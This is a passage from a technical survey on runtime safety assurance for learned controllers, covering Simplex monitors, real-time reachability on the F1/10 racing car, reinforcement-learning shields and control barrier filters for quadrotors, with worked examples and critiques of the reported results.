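A linear model of a quadrotor with 12 state variables under its backup controller is a table of 144 numbers (576 bytes). Each simulated step takes 144 multiplications, about as many as one evaluation of the quadratic V from the previous section. A simulation of 100 steps therefore needs little more memory than V but roughly a hundred times the computation. This takes about 2 milliseconds at the speed at which the Nordic microcontroller ran the policies of Cao and colleagues, and nonlinear models take longer.

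Both methods depend on a model of the machine. With a stored formula, the designer can study the effect of model errors in advance and shrink the set to allow for them. In a simulation, errors build up along the path. Over a prediction of length T, a constant error e in the predicted acceleration shifts the predicted position by eT²/2, so doubling T quadruples the shift. But a simulation is easier to update. If the drone picks up a load, the monitor needs only a new value for the mass, whereas a stored set may need a new design.

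Engineers can combine a stored backup set with simulation. The larger the set, the shorter the simulation needed to reach it. They must also allow for collisions that could occur between two safe simulated points. Hobbs and colleagues recommend using smaller steps or adding a margin around the obstacles.

The F-16 fighter already uses a system of this kind, with a human pilot as the primary controller. The system predicts the path of one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and flies the manoeuvre when that path would come within a buffer distance of the mapped terrain. In May 2016 it recovered an aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground after the student pilot passed out in a turn.

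### One step with a linear model

The cheapest prediction looks only one command ahead. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it. Fewer commands save computation and radio traffic, but the monitor can intervene only when the next command is due, so it has to judge the whole holding time τ in advance. For an inverted pendulum that leans at angle q, it computes

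q̂ = q + τ·q̇ + ½τ²·q̈

where q̇ is the rate of lean and q̈ is the acceleration that a linear model gives for the current state and the proposed command. If q̂ exceeds a threshold in either direction, the backup takes over for the shortest holding time, 0.05 seconds. The backup is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies each state variable by a fixed gain. Its designer computes the gains to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands.

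The pendulum's linear model is q̈ = 15q + 3u, where u is the motor torque, at most 2 newton metres, and the threshold is 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees). Suppose the pendulum leans by 0.05 radians and is falling at 0.2 radians per second, and the policy proposes no torque for 0.4 seconds. Then q̈ is 0.75, and

q̂ = 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.19

so the monitor rejects the proposal. The backup applies −10.92 × 0.05 − 2.88 × 0.2 = −1.12 newton metres instead. If the policy had proposed the same torque for only 0.2 seconds, q̂ would have been 0.105 and the monitor would have allowed it.

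This arithmetic takes very little computation, but it treats the acceleration as constant, and a falling pendulum accelerates more the further it leans. Starting from 0.04 radians and 0.15 radians per second, again with no torque for 0.4 seconds, q̂ is 0.148 radians, so the monitor allows the command. An exact solution of the same linear model gives 0.185 radians, which exceeds both the threshold and the 0.183 radians at which the lean alone makes the backup demand full torque. Haroon and colleagues report zero breaches of the threshold "by construction", but the formula does not rule out this breach.

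On the linear model, each backup command provably lowers a Lyapunov function V, provided the motors can deliver the command in full. This holds for the pendulum, for a cart-pole and for a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. A variable can still exceed its limit, because it can grow while V falls. The proof fails for a quadrotor in three dimensions. The designers computed the gains for continuous correction, but the backup holds each command for 0.04 seconds, so it overcorrects and some deviations grow by 19 percent per command. The trained policy never triggered this backup in the tests, so the tests are little evidence of how well the monitor would work.

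In simulation, the pendulum policy held its commands for 0.40 seconds on average, about twice as long as a conventional method that picks the holding time from a Lyapunov function. When Haroon and colleagues replaced the monitor's override with a penalty during training, the resulting policies spent up to 35 percent of their steps beyond the threshold. When the researchers made the cart-pole 30 percent lighter than the model assumed, the monitor intervened in 14 percent of steps, and every run finished safely.

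### Checking a plan instead of a controller

All the monitors described so far need a verified backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement. Its monitor checks a result, as in Sha's sorting example, so it doesn't matter which program produced it.

In every control period, the policy proposes a command. The backup controller, which may itself be a neural network, adds further commands to form a plan that should bring the machine to a permanently safe state. The monitor then simulates the plan. If the plan breaks no rule and ends in a state where the machine can safely repeat the last command forever, the monitor stores the plan and sends its first command, which is the one the policy proposed, to the actuators. Otherwise it discards the plan and sends the next command from the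 plan it stored earlier. It does the same if the policy, the backup controller or the check takes too long.

The safety theorem guarantees that the machine never breaks a rule, whatever the policy and the backup controller output. The machine must start with a stored safe plan, and the monitor must accept only plans that stay safe forever under every disturbance the model allows. The guarantee holds because, after the machine carries out the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan.

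A monitor that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues add another theorem. The policy stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a way to reach safety, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real backups fail to find some safe plans and real monitors reject some, which reduces performance but not safety.

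The plans take up little memory. A plan of 100 commands for four rotors takes 1.6 kilobytes, and the monitor has to hold two. But a fixed list of rotor speeds would be a poor plan for a real quadrotor, because it can't react to a gust. Mehmood and colleagues use plans made of higher-level commands, such as accelerations or turns, and these depend on a low-level controller that still has to be verified.

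The main test simulated groups of F-16s, each described by 16 state variables. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, and the primary controller, an ordinary autopilot, steered each one straight across, so they would all have met in the middle. The backup was a set of neural networks that approximate a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system used a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes and was designed mainly for two aircraft. The initial safe plan was for every aircraft to circle clockwise forever. The monitor accepted a new plan only if all aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and ended up flying nearly level and moving away from each other.

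| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks without the monitor | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours, while Black-Box Simplex changed their paths only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern nobody had programmed, similar to a roundabout.

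The tests do not show that the method is fast enough for such a group. On a laptop, the Python simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would cover about 7 seconds of flight in each two-second control period, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Compiled code would be faster, but a flight computer may be slower than a laptop.

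The F-16 monitor also simulated a single future for each plan. For seven robots with a simple linear model, Mehmood and colleagues had the monitor compute all positions the robots might reach, given sensor errors or disturbances. This took about 2 milliseconds on the laptop. With sensor errors, the range of possible positions widened along the plan because a fixed list of commands does not correct deviations.

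### Bounding every possible future

A machine's reachable set is the set of all states it might reach within a given time. The exact set is usually impossible to compute for a nonlinear machine, so the monitor computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. If this larger set touches no obstacle, the machine cannot collide with one within that time.

Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, made this calculation fit into a control period. They combined it with a recoverable set computed in advance and proved the combination safe. For an inverted pendulum with limited motor torque, the region in which the policy could operate was 227 percent larger than with an earlier method. Their algorithm is an anytime algorithm, which means that it has a usable answer early and improves it for as long as time remains. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues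 (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, adapted it to a model racing car. Their version works as follows:

1. The monitor takes the policy's command and draws a box around the current state, large enough to allow for errors in the measurements. In a car's case, the box is a range for each of its position, speed and heading.
2. It divides the next second into ten steps of 0.1 seconds. For each step, it uses the model to bound how far each side of the box can move, and draws a new box that contains every state the car could be in during that step.
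3. It enlarges the boxes by the size of the car and compares them with the walls, the obstacles and similar boxes for other cars. If none of them touch, the command is safe. If a box touches something, the command counts as unsafe for now.
4. It measures the time used so far and estimates how long another pass would take. If the estimate exceeds the time left, it stops and returns the answer of the last complete pass.
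5. Otherwise it halves the time step and starts again from the original box.

Each new pass halves the step, which doubles the number of boxes from 10 to 20, then to 40. The work grows with the number of boxes, so each pass takes about twice as long as the one before, and about as long as all earlier passes together. Extra time therefore adds few passes. When Musau and colleagues raised the time limit from 10 to 25 milliseconds in simulation, the average number of passes rose only from about 4 to 5.

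Each additional pass makes the prediction more precise. At 1.5 metres per second, the car covers 15 centimetres during one step of the first pass, so each box must be at least that much longer than the car. After three halvings of the step, the extra length is less than 2 centimetres. A coarse pass can cause a false trip because its large boxes may touch a wall that the car would not hit. But it can't miss a collision, since even the coarsest boxes contain every state the model allows. Stopping early therefore makes the monitor more cautious but not unsound. This holds only if the monitor completes each pass it relies on, because a half-finished pass doesn't cover the later part of the predicted second.

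### The F1/10 car

The F1/10 car is a tenth the size of a real one and carries a Jetson TX2. It receives 20 steering commands per second, and the reachability check may use 25 of the 50 milliseconds between them. The prediction covers one second because the car could stop within about that time at the speeds tested, up to 1.5 metres per second. After an intervention, the monitor provides hysteresis by returning control only once the policy's proposals have been safe for 30 control periods in a row (1.5 seconds).

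An earlier conference paper on the same car, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues' *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tested four learned policies with a slightly shorter wait of 25 periods. Imitation learning produced two of them, a camera network with 1.6 million parameters and a network with 4,685 parameters that used nine laser distances. Reinforcement learning produced the other two, a network of the same small design and a single table of weights applied to 271 laser distances. The researchers trained all four on a simulated track without obstacles, then placed six traffic cones on it.

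In 1,440 simulated runs behind the monitor, the car collided 93 times. On the real car, which drove on a smaller track without cones, there were no collisions in 80 runs. If those runs are representative, this shows with 99 percent confidence that fewer than about 6 percent of such runs would end in a collision. It also says little about the policies, which seldom had command on the real track. The table gives the average share of time for which they did, at 1 metre per second:

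| Learned policy | Simulation, with cones | Simulation, no cones | Real car, no cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 54% | 79% | 10% |
| Small network, imitation | 61% | 95% | 14% |
| Small network, reinforcement | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| Table of weights, reinforcement | 46% | 50% | 24% |

The check assumes that the car holds its current steering angle for a full second. Most of the real track was less than a metre wide, so the predicted path hits a wall most of the time, even when the policy would have turned in time. Musau and colleagues would prefer to simulate the policy's later commands as well. If the policy takes camera images as input, however, the monitor would have to generate the images the camera would see along the way, and it is unclear how to do that reliably.

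The 2022 study compared runs with and without the monitor, in a simulator with other cars on the track. It used the camera network and two conventional controllers, one that follows the centre line and one that steers for the widest gap. Each drove 60 one-minute runs in each condition. Converted from percentages into runs, the collisions were:

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor |
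|---|---|---|
| Centre-line follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor clearly helped the camera network and the centre-line follower. Musau and colleagues write that it also reduced collisions for the gap follower, but their figures show an increase. All ten collisions happened at the lowest speed with the smaller number of cars on the track, and every run under those conditions ended in a collision. They do not explain this.

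The remaining collisions are possible because nobody had verified the backup controller, a cautious version of the same gap follower that drives at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stops if an obstacle comes within half a metre. The check never simulates this backup, so it can establish that the policy's command leads to no collision within a second, but not that the backup could still save the car afterwards. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car can therefore enter a state from which every path ends in a collision. They eliminated the collisions in later runs by predicting further ahead, but the backup then controlled the car much more often.

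Uncertainty about the car similarly reduces the network's time in command. Further simulations with the camera network varied the model's parameters by a given percentage and enlarged the boxes to match. With no variation, the network was in command 80 percent of the time. This fell to 63 percent at 20 percent variation and 37 percent at 40 percent variation. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the network's share at 40 percent variation was 18 percent.

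With the 25-millisecond limit, the check on the Jetson took about 10 milliseconds on average and overran in at most 0.07 percent of control periods, or roughly once every 70 seconds. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, it overran in up to 1.7 percent. The learned policies ran on a separate computer during these tests because the camera network took up too much of the Jetson, so the figures do not measure the check's timing with a policy running on the same board.

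The car also ran ordinary Linux rather than a real-time operating system. Linux can interrupt the check at any moment, so Musau and colleagues could report only the longest times they observed. In one setting, the longest check of each run averaged 31.6 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 17.8, so in at least one run a check probably took longer than the 50-millisecond control period.

Reachability checks can run faster than this. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2021), in *Safety from in-the-loop reachability for cyber-physical systems*, computed reachable sets for a ten-variable model of two multirotors on embedded hardware up to 100 times a second. However, a speed reached in tests does not guarantee a worst-case execution time. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, derived a bound by fixing the algorithm's precision before it starts, according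 to the time left until the deadline, which limits the number of repetitions. Their lowest bound on an Infineon XMC4500 microcontroller was 32.9 milliseconds, which would fit into the car's control period but not into the 10 or 20 milliseconds of the quadrotor policies described earlier.

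## Shields that block unsafe actions

The F1/10 car's monitor may spend half of each control period working out where the car could go next. With a shield, a desktop computer calculates at the design stage which actions are safe in every state of a simplified model, so the embedded computer only has to look up the answer. The method suits policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, but continuous commands need a different kind of filter.

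### From a safety rule to a table of allowed actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield from a safety rule and a finite model of the machine's surroundings. They write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank with an inflow valve. Its rule includes

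G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The first two parts forbid the tank to run dry or overflow. The third reduces wear by keeping a valve closed for a total of three seconds once it closes, and a matching part keeps it open for the same time once it opens. The method handles only rules that are broken at a definite moment. It cannot handle "the tank is eventually refilled", because no finite record can show that this rule has been broken.

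The finite model describes how the tank can behave. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second. The model doesn't need probabilities or the heater's energy use, which the policy is supposed to learn.

The designer then treats rule and model as a game. In each step, one player picks an action and the other picks the worst outcome the model permits. The first player loses if the game ever reaches a forbidden state. The winning region W contains all states from which the first player can avoid losing forever. It is the recoverable set of the best backup controller that could exist in the model. A computer finds it by repeated deletion:

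W₀ = all states that obey the rule

Wₖ₊₁ = all states in Wₖ in which at least one action leads only to states in Wₖ

The computation stops when a round deletes nothing, which must happen because the model is finite. The shield then allows an action if all its possible outcomes lie in W.

A 10-litre version of the tank is small enough to work through by hand. A state consists of the level in whole litres, the valve's position, and the number of seconds (0, 1 or 2) before the valve may move again. The level changes by 0 to +2 litres per second with the valve open and by −1 to 0 with it closed. Levels 1 to 9 satisfy the rule, so W₀ has 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 states.

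1. The first round deletes six states. If the valve must stay open at level 8 or 9, the tank may overflow within a second, and if it must stay closed at level 1, the tank may run dry.
2. The second round deletes three more. If the valve must stay open for two seconds at level 6 or 7, the tank may reach one of the deleted states after the first second. The same holds for a valve that must stay closed for two seconds at level 2.
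3. The third round deletes nothing, and 45 states remain.

When the valve is free to move, the shield allows:

| Level | Valve now open | Valve now closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay open | open |
| 2–3 | stay open | either |
| 4–7 | either | stay closed |
| 8–9 | close | stay closed |

Opening the valve at 4 litres doesn't immediately break a rule, but three seconds of full inflow could raise the level to 10 litres. For the same reason, the shield for the full-sized tank forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The game for that tank has 602 states.

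Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some course of events possible in the model would then break the rule, whatever the policy did afterwards.

### Masking an action or replacing it

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that passes this list to the training algorithm as a mask, with one yes or no for each action. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. It can therefore protect a policy trained without a shield.

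The two kinds of shield affect learning differently. With a mask, the policy never tries an unsafe action and wastes no training on it. With replacement, the training algorithm must give the rejected action either a penalty or the ordinary reward, and neither guarantees that the policy learns to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training in both cases. They also give the policy access to the shield's internal state. Otherwise, the tank's policy could sometimes open the valve at level 3 and sometimes not, for no reason visible in its inputs.

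Adding the shield only after training can worsen a policy's performance. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated car to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. A policy trained without the shield and corrected by it afterwards had an average cost of 11,371. A policy trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, 39 percent lower. Choosing the replacement actions more carefully reduced the cost by only 5 percent. The unshielded policy had probably learned a driving style that depended on actions the shield later blocked.

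This result supports using a shield during training, but it doesn't show that masking unsafe actions is better than replacing them. In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacement performed better than masking.

### Choosing a better replacement

A shield that always substitutes the same action, such as stopping, can leave a robot standing in front of an obstacle forever. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose the replacement by simulation. Dyna-Q is a learning algorithm that keeps a table with the expected future reward of each action in each state, and it also learns a model on which it can practise. Their shield adds three steps:

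1. It checks whether the policy's preferred actions stay safe over a short horizon, set by a number N. If they do, the robot carries out the first one.
2. If not, the program copies the part of the reward table that covers nearby states. It simulates moves from those states, substitutes a safe action for every unsafe one, and updates the copy with the results.
3. The robot takes the best action according to the copy, or occasionally a random one to escape from loops. A last check replaces this action if it is unsafe.

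Only the last check matters for the safety proof, which assumes that somebody has already supplied a correct safety controller. The simulation serves performance.

Jin and colleagues trained a robot on grids of at most 49 cells and then changed the maps. On one map, new obstacles blocked the learned path. On the other, a gate that had been open in training stayed closed until the third step. The table gives the path length relative to the shortest possible one and the computing time per step:

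| Method | Blocked path | Time per step | Gate | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy retrained on the new map | 1.00 | 0.72 s | 1.35 | 0.73 s |
| Shield that stops the robot | never arrived | – | 1.00 | 0.75 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrived | – | 1.07 | 0.86 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.15 s | 1.06 | 0.94 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.76 s | 1.05 | 0.97 s |

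Without a shield, the original policy collided on both maps. The stopping shield did best at the gate only because the gate soon opened. Looking slightly further ahead was enough to get around the obstacles, but it took longer. Even the retrained policy, which needs little more than a table lookup, took 0.72 seconds per step, so much of the time probably comes from something other than the shield. Still, on the blocked map the prediction added 0.4 seconds for N = 1 and one second for N = 2, which is far too slow for a drone.

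Moving obstacles would make the problem harder. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, which is more than half of these grids.

### What the table costs in memory

To use a table on a machine with continuous measurements, the designer divides each measurement into ranges. A cell is one combination of ranges, and the table holds one bit per action for each cell. Four measurements with 32 ranges each give 32⁴ = 1,048,576 cells. With five actions, the table takes 5,242,880 bits, or 640 KiB. Adding a fifth measurement with 32 ranges increases this to 20 MiB.

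The 640 KiB table never changes, so it could be kept in flash, but it is about 90 times as large as Cao and colleagues' biggest quadrotor policy. The 20 MiB table is too large for a microcontroller's own memory. A table covering all 12 variables of a quadrotor would take 640 pebibytes (about 700 million gigabytes). Even with only four ranges per variable, it would take 10 MiB, whereas a quadratic Lyapunov function needs 312 bytes.

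A lookup is fast, and its worst-case execution time is easy to bound because the program computes one index and reads one entry, whatever the state.

Designers can often shrink the table a great deal, for example by leaving out variables that the rule doesn't depend on. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, shield a cart-pole that only has to keep its pole up, so the cart's position and speed don't matter. A 30 × 30 grid is enough, and with two actions it fits in 225 bytes.

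Second, neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) merges such cells into larger rectangles and stores them as a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the speed below 3?" that ends in a set of allowed actions. In its main example, a player must keep a ball bouncing by deciding every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. Merging reduced the shield for this task from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions. The tree would take about 29 KiB, assuming 10 bytes per question and about one question per region, compared with about 350 KiB for the plain table. The shield for a voltage converter shrank from 136,800 cells to 571 regions.

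Third, the designer can change the coordinates. Between bounces, the ball's height and speed change constantly, but its mechanical energy doesn't. The 2024 study by Brorholt and colleagues kept speed but replaced height with energy, which cut the number of cells from 520,000 to 650, the decision tree from 940 nodes to 49, and the time to compute the shield from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. The machine then has to calculate the energy before each lookup, which takes a few multiplications.

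A short program can also replace the table. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for a quadcopter with tilt angle η and rotation rate ω. The program stores three numbers. It computes a safe command κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω and uses it whenever the policy's command differs from κ by more than 0.59. On average, such programs needed 3.9 times less memory and 2.2 times less time than earlier shields built on long polynomials. But a command can differ greatly from κ and still be safe, so this test can cause false trips.

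A program can save memory by building the shield during operation and storing only the parts it needs. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) does this for shields that permit a limited risk. The paper reports that a shield may need a large set of recorded histories before it stops blocking too much, which would reduce the memory savings.

### When the machine differs from the model

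The proof covers the finite model, which treats all states within a cell alike. The 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues proves that the shield is also safe for every real state in a cell if the model lists every cell that the machine could reach from any point in that cell.

The shield can be overly cautious because the model may combine a move from one corner of a cell with a later move from the opposite corner of the next, and so predict paths that no real machine could follow. In an example from the 2024 study, an object circles an obstacle without touching it, but on a coarse grid the deletion procedure marks every cell unsafe. The cart-pole's shield fails in the same way with 20 × 20 cells, but 30 × 30 are enough.

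Listing every reachable cell is difficult. For the bouncing ball, a method that provably misses none took 41 hours. Simulating 16 starting points per cell took 19 minutes, but sampling can miss an outcome. On a coarser grid, a shield built with four points per cell failed to prevent an unsafe run, while one built with 16 had no failures in a million runs with random actions.

*Uppaal Coshy* also relies on sampling. In its main test, none of 10,000 two-minute runs failed, so the failure rate is at most 0.053 percent per run, with 99 percent confidence. This bound is equivalent to about 1.6 percent per hour, far above the limit of one in a billion used in aviation.

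Other gaps remain even if the list is complete. These grid shields check safety only at the end of each control period, while the Simplex proof requires safety throughout it. A sensor error can also make the program look up the wrong cell. To guard against this, the program can look up every cell compatible with the measurement and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. But there may be no such action unless the designer included the sensor error in the game from the start.

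The most serious gap is behaviour missing from the model. Suppose the 10-litre tank springs a leak and loses 2 litres per second with the valve closed. At level 4, the shield still allows the valve to close, and the tank runs dry two seconds later, before the valve may open again. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, any observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the controller, because the shield has to work only where the model holds. From then on, every action leads to a winning state, so the shield blocks nothing. A designer can prevent this loss of protection by treating such an observation as an alarm and switching to a backup controller.

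A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however improbable, so adding every conceivable fault to its model can make it too restrictive. If the model allows for a motor failure at any moment, the shield might not let a drone take off. Some shields therefore allow actions whose risk stays below a threshold. But many small risks can add up to a large one, and Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both limit the total risk and leave every safe policy unrestricted.

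The counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends a machine left or right. On each side, the machine can take a safe action or one that is certain to cause harm, and the permitted risk is 50 percent. Two policies stay within the limit while taking the harmful action on only one side, either left or right. The shield's decisions depend only on which side the machine is on, so a shield that blocks neither policy must allow the harmful action on both sides. It would then also allow a policy that takes the harmful action on both sides and is certain to cause harm. To enforce the limit, the shield has to block at least one of the two acceptable policies.

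The probabilities may also be uncertain. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines shields for models that allow for this uncertainty. Such a shield tracks a "violation budget", the maximum permitted probability of breaking the rule during the rest of the run.

### Letting the policy choose only certified controllers

A designer can avoid cells by changing what the policy chooses. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) gave a network 81 feedback controllers for a quadcopter. The network picks one every 0.1 seconds, and that controller computes the motor commands.

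The controllers differ in how strongly they react to errors, but they share one Lyapunov function, V(z) = zᵀPz. Here z lists 14 tracking errors, such as the deviations from the planned position and speed, and P is a fixed matrix. If the planned path is smooth enough, V does not rise on the boundary V = ρ under any of the 81 controllers, so the errors stay within the boundary regardless of the order in which the network picks the controllers. This rules out the growth seen in the cart that gained speed when two stable controllers alternated. The network can also explore freely during training without a monitor to keep the errors within their limits.

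The proof assumes an exact model, no delay and motors that never reach their limits. It covers only the tracking errors, so a quadcopter that follows its plan perfectly can still hit a wall.

The library's 81 sets of 14 gains take only about 4.5 kilobytes. The network's roughly 111,000 parameters take about 450 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers, more than 60 times as much memory as the largest quadrotor policy of Cao and colleagues.

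All tests took place in a simulator. To test the certificate, Tsai and colleagues started 700 flights at 5 to 90 percent of the permitted V, some with controllers picked at random. None crossed the boundary. In the main task, the quadcopter had to fly about 1.1 metres, arrive within 3.66 seconds and hover. The researchers trained five networks and tested each in 40 new scenarios. The networks' average hover error was 10.9 millimetres, 18 percent lower than the 13.3 millimetres of the library's middle controller used alone.

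Another set of networks chose from a second library of 81 controllers. Each of these was stable on its own, but the search found no Lyapunov function that they all shared. The table gives the share of flights that stayed physically safe and, after the slash, the share that arrived on time:

| Condition | One fixed controller | Network, certified library | Network, uncertified library |
|---|---|---|---|
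| As modelled | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% / 100% | 100% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100% / 20% | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 6.5% |
| Sensing delay of 60 ms | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
| Wind, wrong model, noise and delay | 100% / 10% | 100% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

The certificate doesn't cover delay, so the results under delay are weaker support for it than they appear. The uncertified library also contained more aggressive controllers, and strong reactions to old measurements can destabilise a machine with or without a certificate. The test cannot separate the effect of the certificate from the effect of less aggressive control. "Physically safe" was also a loose standard for such a short flight, because it allowed the quadcopter to drift up to 6 metres sideways and tilt by 60 degrees.

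The single fixed controller was as safe as the certified network in every condition and more punctual in wind. When the researchers raised the delay to 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe.

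## Barrier filters that correct a command

A barrier filter changes the policy's command only as much as safety requires. Engineers can use one for continuous commands, such as motor speed, whereas a shield chooses from a short list of actions. If a drone flies a little too fast towards a tree, a Simplex monitor does nothing until the last moment when the drone can still avoid it. A barrier filter makes the drone slow down earlier and steer slightly to one side, while leaving the policy mostly in control.

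### The barrier condition

The filter needs a function h of the state x that is zero or positive wherever the machine may be. Let ḣ(x, u) be the rate at which h changes if the machine receives the command u in state x. The filter accepts u if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

where α is a positive number. So h may fall, but only in proportion to what is left of it. At worst it shrinks like e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. For a robot that takes speed commands and must not touch a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second from half a metre.

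The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, in every state with h(x) ≥ 0, the actuators can deliver at least one command that meets the condition. The ellipse h = 1 − V from the Simplex section qualifies because V never rises under its backup controller, so h never falls. The same stored inequality can serve as either a switching rule or a barrier.

### The nearest safe command

A quadrotor's command acts more like an acceleration than a speed, and an acceleration has no immediate effect on how fast the distance to an obstacle changes. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, therefore applies the condition twice. Let r be the drone's horizontal position relative to the centre of a round obstacle, v its velocity, and d the sum of the obstacle's radius, the drone's radius and a safety margin.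 The barrier is h = ‖r‖² − d². The first application defines ψ = ḣ + α₁h, which must stay non-negative, and the second requires ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ. Written out, this is a linear inequality for the acceleration u:

aᵀu ≥ b, with a = 2r and b = −2‖v‖² − 2(α₁ + α₂)·rᵀv − α₁α₂h

The commands that satisfy it all lie on one side of a straight line. If the desired command u_des lies on the wrong side, the shortest way to the line runs at right angles to it, which is the direction of a. Putting u = u_des + s·a into aᵀu = b gives s = (b − aᵀu_des)/‖a‖², so the filter's output is

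u = u_des + a · max(0, b − aᵀu_des) / ‖a‖²

The maximum ensures that a command already on the safe side passes unchanged.

Suppose d is 1 metre and both α₁ and α₂ are 2 per second. The drone is at r = (−2, 1) and flies in the direction (1, 0) at 1.5 metres per second. The policy commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared in the same direction. Then h = 4, a = (−4, 2) and b = 3.5. Since aᵀu_des is −4, the shortfall is 7.5. Dividing by ‖a‖² = 20 gives 0.375, so the correction is (−1.5, 0.75) and the drone receives (−0.5, 0.75). It brakes gently and veers away from the obstacle. If the drone were flying at 1 metre per second, the filter would change the same command to (0.6, 0.2), which still speeds the drone up.

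Given a and b, filtering a command with n components takes 3n multiplications, 3n − 1 additions or subtractions, one division and one comparison. For the drone's two accelerations, that is 6 multiplications, and computing a and b takes another 11. The total of 17 multiplications is about a ninth of what evaluating a quadrotor's quadratic Lyapunov function takes, and it is the same in every control period.

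In Rahmadiansah's simulations, the unfiltered drone went about 1.4 to 1.6 metres into the protected zones around the obstacles. With the filter, its smallest clearance was between 0 and 1 millimetre. A barrier filter lets the machine go up to the boundary, so the safety margin in d has to cover every error in position, model and timing. The simulated drone was a point that accelerated exactly as commanded, so there were few such errors.

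### Several constraints and limited motors

With two obstacles, the correction for one can push the drone towards the other, and the nearest safe command may lie where two lines cross. Motor limits add more lines. The filter then has to find the command that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² subject to several linear inequalities, which is a quadratic program.

The hard part is finding which of the inequalities determine the answer. Most solvers search for them step by step, and the number of steps depends on the problem's data, which change in every control period. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, point out that active-set methods, a common family of solvers, can need exponentially many steps in the worst case. Practical interior-point methods are usually fast but sometimes fail to converge. Engineers often cap the number of steps, but Wu and colleagues call this cheating because the answer at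 the cap may be inaccurate.

There may also be no solution. If the drone from the example is in the same place but moving at 2 metres per second, b rises to 8. If its motors can accelerate it by at most 1 metre per second squared along each axis, the largest possible value of aᵀu is 4 + 2 = 6, so no available command meets the condition. Yet the drone is in no great danger, since flying straight on would only graze the protected zone. Because no command works, h with these values of α is not a control barrier function for a drone with such weak motors. Smaller values of α would have made the filter brake earlier, so the drone would not have reached that position at that speed.

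Rahmadiansah's safety proof assumes that the program has a solution at every moment and that the filter considers every obstacle that matters. To save time, the filter can leave out obstacles beyond a chosen distance, but that distance must be large enough that each obstacle enters the calculation before the drone's approach speed makes ψ negative.

### A solver with a fixed number of steps

The solver EIQP deals with both problems. It reaches a chosen accuracy ε after exactly

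N = ⌈ log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1)) ⌉

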